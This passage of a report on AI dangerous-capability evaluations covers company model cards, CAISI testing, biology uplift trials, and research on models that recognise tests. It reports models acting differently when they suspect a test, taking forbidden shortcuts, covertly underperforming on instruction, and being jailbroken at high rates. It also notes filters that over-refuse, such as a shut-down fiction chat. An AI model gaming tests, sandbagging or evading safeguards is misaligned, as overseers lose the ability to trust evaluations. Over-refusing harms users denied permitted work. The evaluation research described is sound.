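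The biology results are harder to interpret. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on SecureBio's virology questions and 79.6% on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA. OpenAI's indicative thresholds for its versions of these tests are 31% and 54%. Yet xAI concluded that Grok 4.6 was below xAI's own thresholds for dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses. The two companies may well grade answers differently, since Astra scored only 41.4% on ProtocolQA. They also consider different users. OpenAI's High threshold concerns help for novices, whereas xAI judged that Grok 4.6 would give limited help to someone already trained. But xAI doesn't print its thresholds next to the scores, so readers of the card can't check its conclusion.

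The card does contain tests of the model's ability to do AI research, which the Future of Life Institute had found missing in June. xAI presents them as a selling point. On 29 tasks from its engineers' daily work, such as debugging training runs, Grok 4.6 scored 61.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 52.6%. xAI also asked an earlier version of the model to speed up its own software. In five hours the model worked through 297 possible improvements and proposed seven changes, three of which xAI now uses. They made the model 1.5% to 3.1% faster, depending on the stage of processing. OpenAI and Anthropic would treat such results as evidence about a dangerous capability, but xAI does not compare them with any threshold.

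xAI promises in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) to do a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year, and says it may run smaller evaluations at certain trigger points in between. That is infrequent for a company that released Grok 4.20 in April and Grok 4.6 in August. The Future of Life Institute also found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argued that the first version of the framework would do very little to reduce risk.

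### Z.ai

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company reported no results for hacking or safeguards, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Two months later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and gave scores on three hacking benchmarks. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 past flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

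This jump also matters for GLM-5.2, because both models have the same base and all the improvement came from further training. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so a skilled group with enough computing power could have tried similar training itself. Tests on GLM-5.2 as released would have understated what an attacker might eventually get from it.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks for safety testing, according to Axios's *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai also ran trials with two universities and several Chinese security firms, which uncovered 2,436 confirmed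 flaws in 269 software projects, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). This is strong evidence that the model can find flaws in real software, but it does not show how much the model would help an attacker. The model card has no results from the safety testing and nothing on biology.

Z.ai may be making the delay a regular practice. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) notes that the company offered GLM-5.4 to subscribers in November before publishing a full technical introduction. Song (2026), writing for the Korean news site Wikitree, reports that the weights will be released after a safety check.

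### What silence shows

A company that reports no tests may have run none, tested privately, or published the results as ordinary benchmarks, as xAI did for AI research capabilities. The more often companies that test also publish their results, the more strongly a missing report suggests that no tests were run.

A company's silence about testing is stronger evidence that it didn't test if its peers routinely publish than if they rarely do. Suppose half of 100 developers test for dangerous capabilities. If 80% of the testers publish, 60 companies are silent, and 10 of them, or about 17%, have tested. If only 20% of the testers publish, 90 companies are silent, and 40 of them, or about 44%, have tested. American developers usually publish system cards, whereas Chinese developers have had little reason to.

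Even in the United States, a company may test a model without reporting the tests at launch. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. According to Fortune (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, told critics that xAI had run dangerous-capability tests, but he gave no results. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, several weeks after the launch. If Hendrycks was right, the missing report in July did not mean that xAI had skipped testing.

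DeepSeek may be a similar case. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, reported that the company had tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking but had not published the results. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single source, and it concerns models older than V4. Still, it suggests that DeepSeek's silence may not mean the company ignores these dangers.

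The Future of Life Institute asked companies about their testing in a 2026 survey, but of these five, only Z.ai answered. It said it had commissioned no external testing before release. This answer is much more informative than a missing report, but it does not establish whether Z.ai tested internally, and it predates the trials of GLM-5.3.

There is less evidence about Alibaba and Mistral. Alibaba splits safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team, so it has people who could run tests for dangerous capabilities. At Mistral, the institute found that leaders consistently play down frontier risk, which makes private testing less likely. But Mistral has signed the European Commission's code, under which companies report on their riskiest models to the Commission's AI Office. They need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps manage the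 risk. A European company could therefore test a model and report to its regulator while publishing almost nothing.

### Chinese rules on testing

China requires companies to test their models, but mostly for things other than dangerous capabilities. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they don't cover internal deployment.

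A technical standard from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, gives the details and lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power, discrimination, and breaches of privacy or commercial secrets. The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000. The company must also have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

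Such a test rewards a model for refusing, whereas in a dangerous-capability evaluation a refusal hides the capability that testers want to measure. A model could pass the Chinese test and still contain everything an attacker needs, as long as it refused direct requests. The results go to regulators, so a company can comply fully without publishing anything.

The standard tells companies to watch for longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for them. *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a Chinese standards committee issued in September 2025, covers weapons and loss of control in more depth, but it is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the ratings of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely reflect this regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

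Chinese researchers have themselves tested models for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers seven risks, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and uncontrolled AI research. For each risk, it set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable danger. No model crossed a red line, but the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. Those models are now well out of date, but the study shows that China had the expertise for such tests long before GLM-5.2 appeared without any cyber test results.

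### When governments and researchers run the tests

CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's help because it downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the set-up worked. It then compared the model with American models whose outer layer of safeguards, such as filters, had been switched off. The second test in the table uses difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

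| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. CAISI's ExploitBench figure for GLM-5.2 is close to the 24.4% that Z.ai later published, which is some reason to trust Z.ai's benchmark scores. DeepSeek was further behind. CAISI estimated 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the capture-the-flag challenges, and in a separate evaluation put the model's general abilities about eight months behind the frontier.

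CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). But it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building attacks without any stated bad intent. In tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

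GLM-5.3 was much stronger than the earlier model, and CAISI found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic. In Anthropic's own tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but it fits what CAISI and SaferAI found with the earlier model. The security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, break instructions, as Pogorelec reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

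These tests fill only some of the gaps. CAISI's biology questions for GLM-5.2 measured how often and how fully the model answered, not whether its answers were right, so they can't show how much it would help someone make a weapon. The assessment didn't cover automated AI research or loss of control. Outside testers have also focused on certain companies. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, lists evaluations of models from DeepSeek and Z.ai but none that names Alibaba or Mistral.

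### Why open weights raise the stakes

DeepSeek V4, Mistral Large 3 and the GLM models up to GLM-5.3 have open weights, and a company cannot take such a release back. If OpenAI discovers after launch that a model is more dangerous than it thought, it can add filters, ban users or withdraw the model. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, according to Axios. The model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, shows about 410,000 downloads in one month.

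Most safeguards aren't included in the weights either. Z.ai described three for GLM-5.3: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. The first two run on Z.ai's service, so someone who runs the model elsewhere can leave them out. The refusal training is in the weights, but users can undo it with a little further training or by altering the weights directly. Tests of an open model should therefore measure what it can do with its refusals removed, but even CAISI left them in place.

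Releasing a model's weights openly helps defenders. After OpenAI's models were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because American models had declined to help. Open weights also let CAISI examine GLM-5.2, whose developer, Z.ai, had reported nothing about its hacking abilities. But CAISI published its assessment at least a month after Z.ai released the weights. Only Z.ai could have run those tests in time to affect the release.

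## Experiments on whether the tests reveal real danger

Most scores that companies report come from written questions or computer tasks. These scores are useful for safety only if they predict what people could do with the model in the real world and if the testers brought out the model's full ability.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Nobody knew whether o3 could help beginners do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. A human uplift trial can answer that question. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker in the threat model and randomly assign them to two groups. One gets the AI model, and the control group gets only what an attacker would have anyway, usually the internet. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in success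 probably comes from the model.

In good trials, the graders also don't know which group produced the work, and the researchers say in advance which result will count as the main one. If they didn't choose the main result in advance, they could measure 20 unrelated things and report whichever looked best. Even if the model had no effect, they would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level.

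### Beginners in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research group formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, helped fund it and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

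The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. For eight weeks they worked alone, four hours a day, on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

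The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of those without it (6.6%).

The trial had only nine successes, too few to measure the effect precisely. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected, which left the trial only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is weak evidence against a moderate effect, but fairly good evidence against a very large one.

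Most of the other measures favoured the AI group. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

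One explanation for the disappointing main result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and can't easily get from text. In the DNA task, 56 participants in the AI group requested the right materials but only 12 finished, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans explain in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces of DNA and then used those. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) on the original count.

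The models in the trial often gave bad advice, and models from 2026 no longer make the same mistakes, so a repeat might find a larger effect. Nobody can know, though, how many of the misled participants would have failed at the lab work anyway. Jia, Bostock and Mak, also writing for SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection.

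*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller trial of this kind at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Employees with no laboratory experience tried to insert DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a small protein. The pilot had at most ten participants, too few to separate a real effect from luck.

### Trials on paper and on screen

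Researchers can't let participants build weapons, so most trials stop at a written plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest of these trials. A team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights recruited 527 people with little or no relevant scientific training. Each participant planned a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack on behalf of a fictional attacker with a fixed budget.

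Some participants used an unreleased AI model from the start, and others had only the internet. Another group wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. This let the team measure the model's help with new plans separately from its help with existing ones. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model. The team counted the uplift as material only if at least one measure improved for both new and revised plans. The improvement also had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale.

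Only the radiological plans met that standard. Yet the experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 69% of cases for chemical weapons and 19% for biological ones, and the share exceeded the team's 10% threshold in every area. A model can apparently give expert instructions without making beginners' plans much better, which is a serious problem for any test that grades only the model's answers. But the team's rule for material uplift is strict, and the experts could only estimate whether a plan would work.

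Trials that use test questions have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio gave biology tests to beginners. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests, and the models alone often scored higher than the beginners who used them.

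Experts may gain more than beginners, because they can spot bad advice and ask better questions. In a 2026 Anthropic trial, reported with Claude Mythos Preview, 33 biologists with PhDs wrote detailed plans for catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with AI earned an average of 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, but the graders judged none of the plans fully workable. No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts in the laboratory.

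One unusual participant can also skew the results of a small trial. If nine people score 10 and one scores 90, the average is 18, nearly twice what most participants scored.

### Why "five times better" needs a baseline

The same ratio can mean very different numbers of added successes, depending on how many people would succeed without the model. A model that makes people five times as likely to succeed at a dangerous task could raise the number who succeed from one in 1,000 to five, adding four successes, or from 100 to 500, adding 400. The ratio can also be small when the effect is large, if the baseline is high. If a model raised the success rate from 40% to 100%, everyone would succeed, but the rate would be only 2.5 times as high.

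The same problem affects the published results. The biology test rates below are the rounded figures given in *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post critical of the study.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core laboratory tasks, beginners | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |
| Cell culture, beginners | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | +13.5 points |
| Biology tests on a computer, beginners | about 5% | about 17% | about 3.4 | about +12 points |
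| Written plans, experts | 37% | 64% | 1.7 | +27 points |

The gains in cell culture and on the computer tests are about the same size in percentage points, but the ratios are very different. The study itself gives a ratio of 4.16 for the computer tests, presumably because it used a statistical model. Readers can't use the table to rank the dangers, because completing a laboratory task, answering a question and writing a plan are different achievements. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies and recommends reporting results separately for each type of user.

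A fivefold rise in laboratory success would increase the chance of an attack by a smaller factor. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* Both figures could be right if, for example, a quarter of the existing risk came from people whose chances of success rose fivefold and the rest of the risk stayed the same. The total would then be 0.75 + 5 × 0.25, or twice the original.

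The Active Site trial was valuable partly because it measured a baseline that experts had disagreed about. If 6.6% of beginners finish the core tasks with the internet alone, a fivefold uplift would mean 33% finish with AI. The trial's confidence interval makes an effect that large unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

### Models change faster than trials

Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, as one of its organisers wrote for METR. The results appeared the following February, when all the models in the trial were at least six months old. Companies typically plan to release a model only days or a few weeks after finishing it, so they can't run an eight-week trial on each one.

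The Future of Life Institute found no human uplift trial on any of the flagship models it assessed for its June 2026 index. Companies instead have to use trials on older models, or the new model's test scores, to infer how much the new model would help people. Researchers have little data on how well those scores predict laboratory ability. The University of Virginia's data science school announced a $3.4 million grant to study this question (*Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*).

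Staff time is a bigger obstacle to running more trials than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions, but it took four people more than a year of concentrated work. An author at METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick tests that companies run on every model. This would help only with models that a company can still restrict after release, so it would not help with open-weight models.

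### How much ability the testers miss

A test can also understate a model's abilities if the testers don't draw out its best performance. GPT-4 Turbo's score on a set of software flaws rose from 5% to 71% without any change to the model. Further training also more than doubled the ExploitBench score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that even where scores don't jump, they often climb steadily as people learn to use the same model better. Companies have no standard correction for this to add to their results, because the gain depends on the task and on how hard the testers have already tried.

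Trials with people are also harder to interpret because they measure the participants' skill as well as the model's. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a picture might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. SecureBio and RAND found that the models of mid-2025 did much worse with badly written prompts. More practice might have helped, but the participants who used AI most were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

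A written test made up of precise questions from experts may therefore overstate how much the model would help a beginner, while a trial with untrained beginners may understate how much the model would help a persistent attacker after months of practice.

### Models that recognise a test

Better tools and training may not be enough if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models can often recognise tests, and larger models do so better. It also notes that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

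Training may unintentionally strengthen this ability. While OpenAI was developing o3, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined versions from successive stages of training, all before any safety training. Zhong (2026) reports for the Chinese technology site IT168 that the share of alignment tests in which the model explicitly wrote that it seemed to be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

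Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models' rate of test recognition rose from near zero to close to the American level within a few months. Constantin (2026), in The Next Web, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models. In December 2026 OpenAI said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarises a report by The Decoder.

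Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses cases where it recognises a test but doesn't say so. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, built *EvalDetectBench* to measure the ability to recognise tests more directly. It measures how reliably a model can distinguish transcripts of the kinds of tests found in system cards from transcripts of real use. It also measures how easy each test is to recognise, so developers can see which ones need to be more realistic.

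A model that recognises a test won't necessarily act on that knowledge. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) examined this at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They gave six models long tasks containing a warning, restriction or obstacle, and compared the models' decisions with similar decisions in real use. All six behaved worse in the tests, though one might expect a model to behave better when it thinks someone is watching.

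Hsu and Arnesen suspect that the models misunderstood what the tests were for. For example, a model might mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and push past a warning it would have obeyed in ordinary work. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured changed the results substantially. The results improved when the description was correct and worsened when it was wrong.

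*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by a writer using the name peralice, describes an experiment that tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The Fable 5.2 result seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding, but it may fit, because the added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single test environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

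Both experiments test how a model behaves, whereas dangerous-capability evaluations measure what it can do. The main worry with those evaluations is that a model might recognise the test and deliberately do badly. OpenAI has shown that GPT-6 Astra can do this covertly when told to, but neither experiment shows a model hiding a dangerous ability without being told to. So far, the evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour is stronger than the evidence that it makes capability scores too low.

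Researchers have some partial remedies. Developers can make tests more realistic, and OpenAI now tracks the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use. In one experiment cited in *A Calibrated Instrument*, researchers adjusted the internal activity of a specially trained model so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Outside testers usually can't do this because they lack access to the model's internal workings.

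### What a failed test proves

Barnett and Thiergart argue that failing every test for a dangerous capability can't prove that a model lacks it, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers have drawn out everything the model can do. Someone may later find a better prompt, build a better tool or train the model further. A model that narrowly fails each part of a task might also learn the missing parts from material a user gives it.

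But to judge the risk of misuse, a company needs to know only what attackers could get the model to do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could establish this in principle, if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. Company testers have some advantages over attackers, because they can use a helpful-only model, train it for the dangerous task and spend heavily on computing power. They lose most of these advantages if the company publishes the model's weights or someone steals them.

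A safety margin can allow for some of what the testers missed. For example, a score of 60% on some test might signal danger, and a helpful-only model with good tools might score 25%. If months of outside work on similar models have never added more than 15 points, attackers will probably stay below 60% for a while. But the margin is only as reliable as that record. GPT-4 Turbo gained 66 points, which would have exceeded almost any margin based on its first score. A margin makes more sense as an addition to serious elicitation than as a substitute for it.

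Trends in scores across models give further evidence. If three successive models score 15%, 20% and 25% with similar effort from the testers, a company can estimate when a later model might reach 60%, and test more often as that point approaches. A score far below the trend might mean that the test had gone wrong or that the model was deliberately underperforming. Barnett and Thiergart object that a dangerous ability may not follow a predictable sequence. It could appear at the same time as the simpler skills that were supposed to give warning of it, so a smooth trend can't guarantee that the next model will be safe.

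Together, these methods can support a claim limited to particular users, access, dangers and periods, such as "beginners who lack the model's weights are unlikely to get substantial help from it with a biological attack over the next six months." The time limit matters because outside developers may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. The same reasoning offers much less reassurance about loss of control, because testers would need to do more than draw out a model's abilities better than human attackers can.

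## Outside readings of the companies' evaluation reports

A company that calls its model safe because of test results needs to explain how the results support that conclusion. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who rates companies' safety work on his website AI Lab Watch, checked whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had done so. He concluded in his review, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, that they mostly had not. He published further analysis on a second site, AI Safety Claims Analysis.

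### High scores and reassuring conclusions

Each company had concluded that at least one of its models lacked some dangerous ability, yet many of the published scores looked high. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but Stein-Perlman argued that a company should explain why it finds such a score reassuring and what result would have changed its conclusion. He found that the companies mostly did neither. He also argued that poor elicitation had made the scores too low, by an amount outsiders couldn't estimate.

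His best example from OpenAI is the biology testing of o3. OpenAI reported four tests. It said o3 was close to saturating one, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, but did not explain why these scores put o3 just short of that point rather than past it.

Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the hardest stages of making a weapon. It published the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests but no human scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) later compared the model's scores with those of experts. Gemini outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts took a harder version of one test.

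Anthropic treated attacks on simulated networks as a key indicator of catastrophic cyber risk. For one set of these tests, it reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all three networks. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, so Opus 4 must have done well, yet Anthropic ruled out dangerous ability.

Stein-Perlman's evidence on elicitation includes some large gaps between scores for the same model. On part of RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, an earlier Claude model scored 0.21 in Anthropic's testing and 0.51 in METR's. Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable but did not explain why. On Google DeepMind's only test of AI research, its model's score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated the result to allow several attempts.

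None of this proves that the models were dangerous. Stein-Perlman cites Meta's hacking tests, which badly underestimated a model's abilities. He thinks the model lacked dangerous hacking ability anyway, but that Meta's tests didn't justify saying so.

One reader asked who decides what counts as a good test. Another said that Claude Sonnet 4 could already find unknown software flaws, so the published hacking results must be too low. A third partly defended the companies, arguing that a model could score well and still be of little practical use, because the tests don't require it to remember and learn over a long project. That may have been true in 2025. But if passing a test means so little, the test is reassuring only while models fail it. Anthropic later described this problem with its quick biology tests.

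Stein-Perlman was unsure how much such tests matter. He expected the results to have little effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions and doubted they would help governments much. OpenAI's pause over Astra in 2026 suggests he was too pessimistic about at least one company.

### From "not capable" to "capable but safeguarded"

Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how the companies had changed their argument by late August 2025. Three months earlier, they were still saying that their models lacked dangerous abilities in biology. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their strongest models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. They argued that safeguards made the models safe to release.

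If a model can't help with a weapon, it matters much less who gets it or whether it refuses. If it can help, the company must show that attackers can't get that help through its service and can't steal the weights and run the model elsewhere. Both protections have to keep working after release, against people who try repeatedly. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting through at least once, so the company also needs to notice and ban such users.

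Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their filters were robust, although not a complete case for safety. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its filters. xAI reported that its model answered no more than 1% of harmful requests even when testers used a jailbreak, but Stein-Perlman noted that the model did not refuse direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin. He acknowledged that xAI might have chosen narrow safeguards deliberately.

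He was more critical of how the companies protected their model weights from theft. RAND has a five-level scale for this kind of security, and he thought current models needed level 3. Google DeepMind claimed level 2, which he found believable but inadequate. OpenAI didn't say which attackers it could keep out. Anthropic claimed protection against organised criminals, but its standard didn't require protection against many insiders. Anthropic had added that exception just before it had to meet the standard.

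A company also has to put the promised safeguards in place. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, should have triggered safeguards against misalignment because it was rated High for cyber capability. The paper lists the release as a case of evading the rules.

Tests of safeguards, like tests of capabilities, give only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a competition that produced more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems. When FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, attacked DeepSeek V4 Pro for its *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill methods succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. One of them, a public jailbreak written for the previous model, worked unchanged.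 Filters can also be too strict. One of Stein-Perlman's readers described Claude Opus shutting down a chat about a fictional galactic empire, apparently because the answer mentioned biological monitoring.

Developers now commonly cite safeguards to justify releasing a model. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of refusals in biology, reports that Anthropic applied strong safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Google DeepMind did the same as a precaution for Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached its alert threshold. The case for releasing Claude Fable 5.1 to the public also depends heavily on its filters, which *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes as the only difference between the two models.

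### Results before and after safeguards

In March 2025, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should test each model with and without its safeguards. Testing without them estimates what an attacker could do after bypassing them or stealing the model's weights, while testing with them shows how well the safeguards work. Bowen and colleagues draw different conclusions from each combination of results.

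| | Safeguarded model refuses dangerous requests | Safeguarded model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability without safeguards | Low risk, probably even with open weights | Release may be safe, but later models will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability without safeguards | Restricted access may be safe if the weights are secure | No release until the safeguards improve |

Their worked example is out of date because it used models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' underlying ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. They then turned the questions into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe.

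OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on capability, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10% to 15%. A capability test alone would have rated the two models about the same. If a capability score of 60% were the threshold for danger, OpenAI might safely have offered o1 through a monitored service, but GPT-4o would have needed stronger safeguards first. GPT-4o's compliance rate is based on only 39 requests, so it has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. Bowen and colleagues present the figures only as an illustration.

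A survey of the companies' reports found that OpenAI published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested a version that rarely refused, but did not report how well the released version's safeguards worked. Google reported only on the safeguarded Gemini 1.5, even though customers could remove the safeguards by training the model further on any data.

One objection is that a company needs only one good argument for safety, so if a model has no dangerous abilities, it may not matter whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing refusals anyway shows whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable model. This is a good reason to run the tests, but skipping them doesn't make the current release any less safe. A company could also assume its model is dangerous and test only the safeguards, but then it wouldn't know how much protection the weights need.

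### The STREAM reporting standard

Bowen and colleagues also found that companies often gave too little detail about their methods. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (August 2025), proposed a standard for what a report should contain. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The standard's 28 criteria, in six groups, cover question sets and similar benchmarks in chemistry and biology, but not human uplift trials or expert red-teaming.

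| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The scores that would suggest the dangerous ability is present or absent |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How closely an automated grader agreed with human experts |
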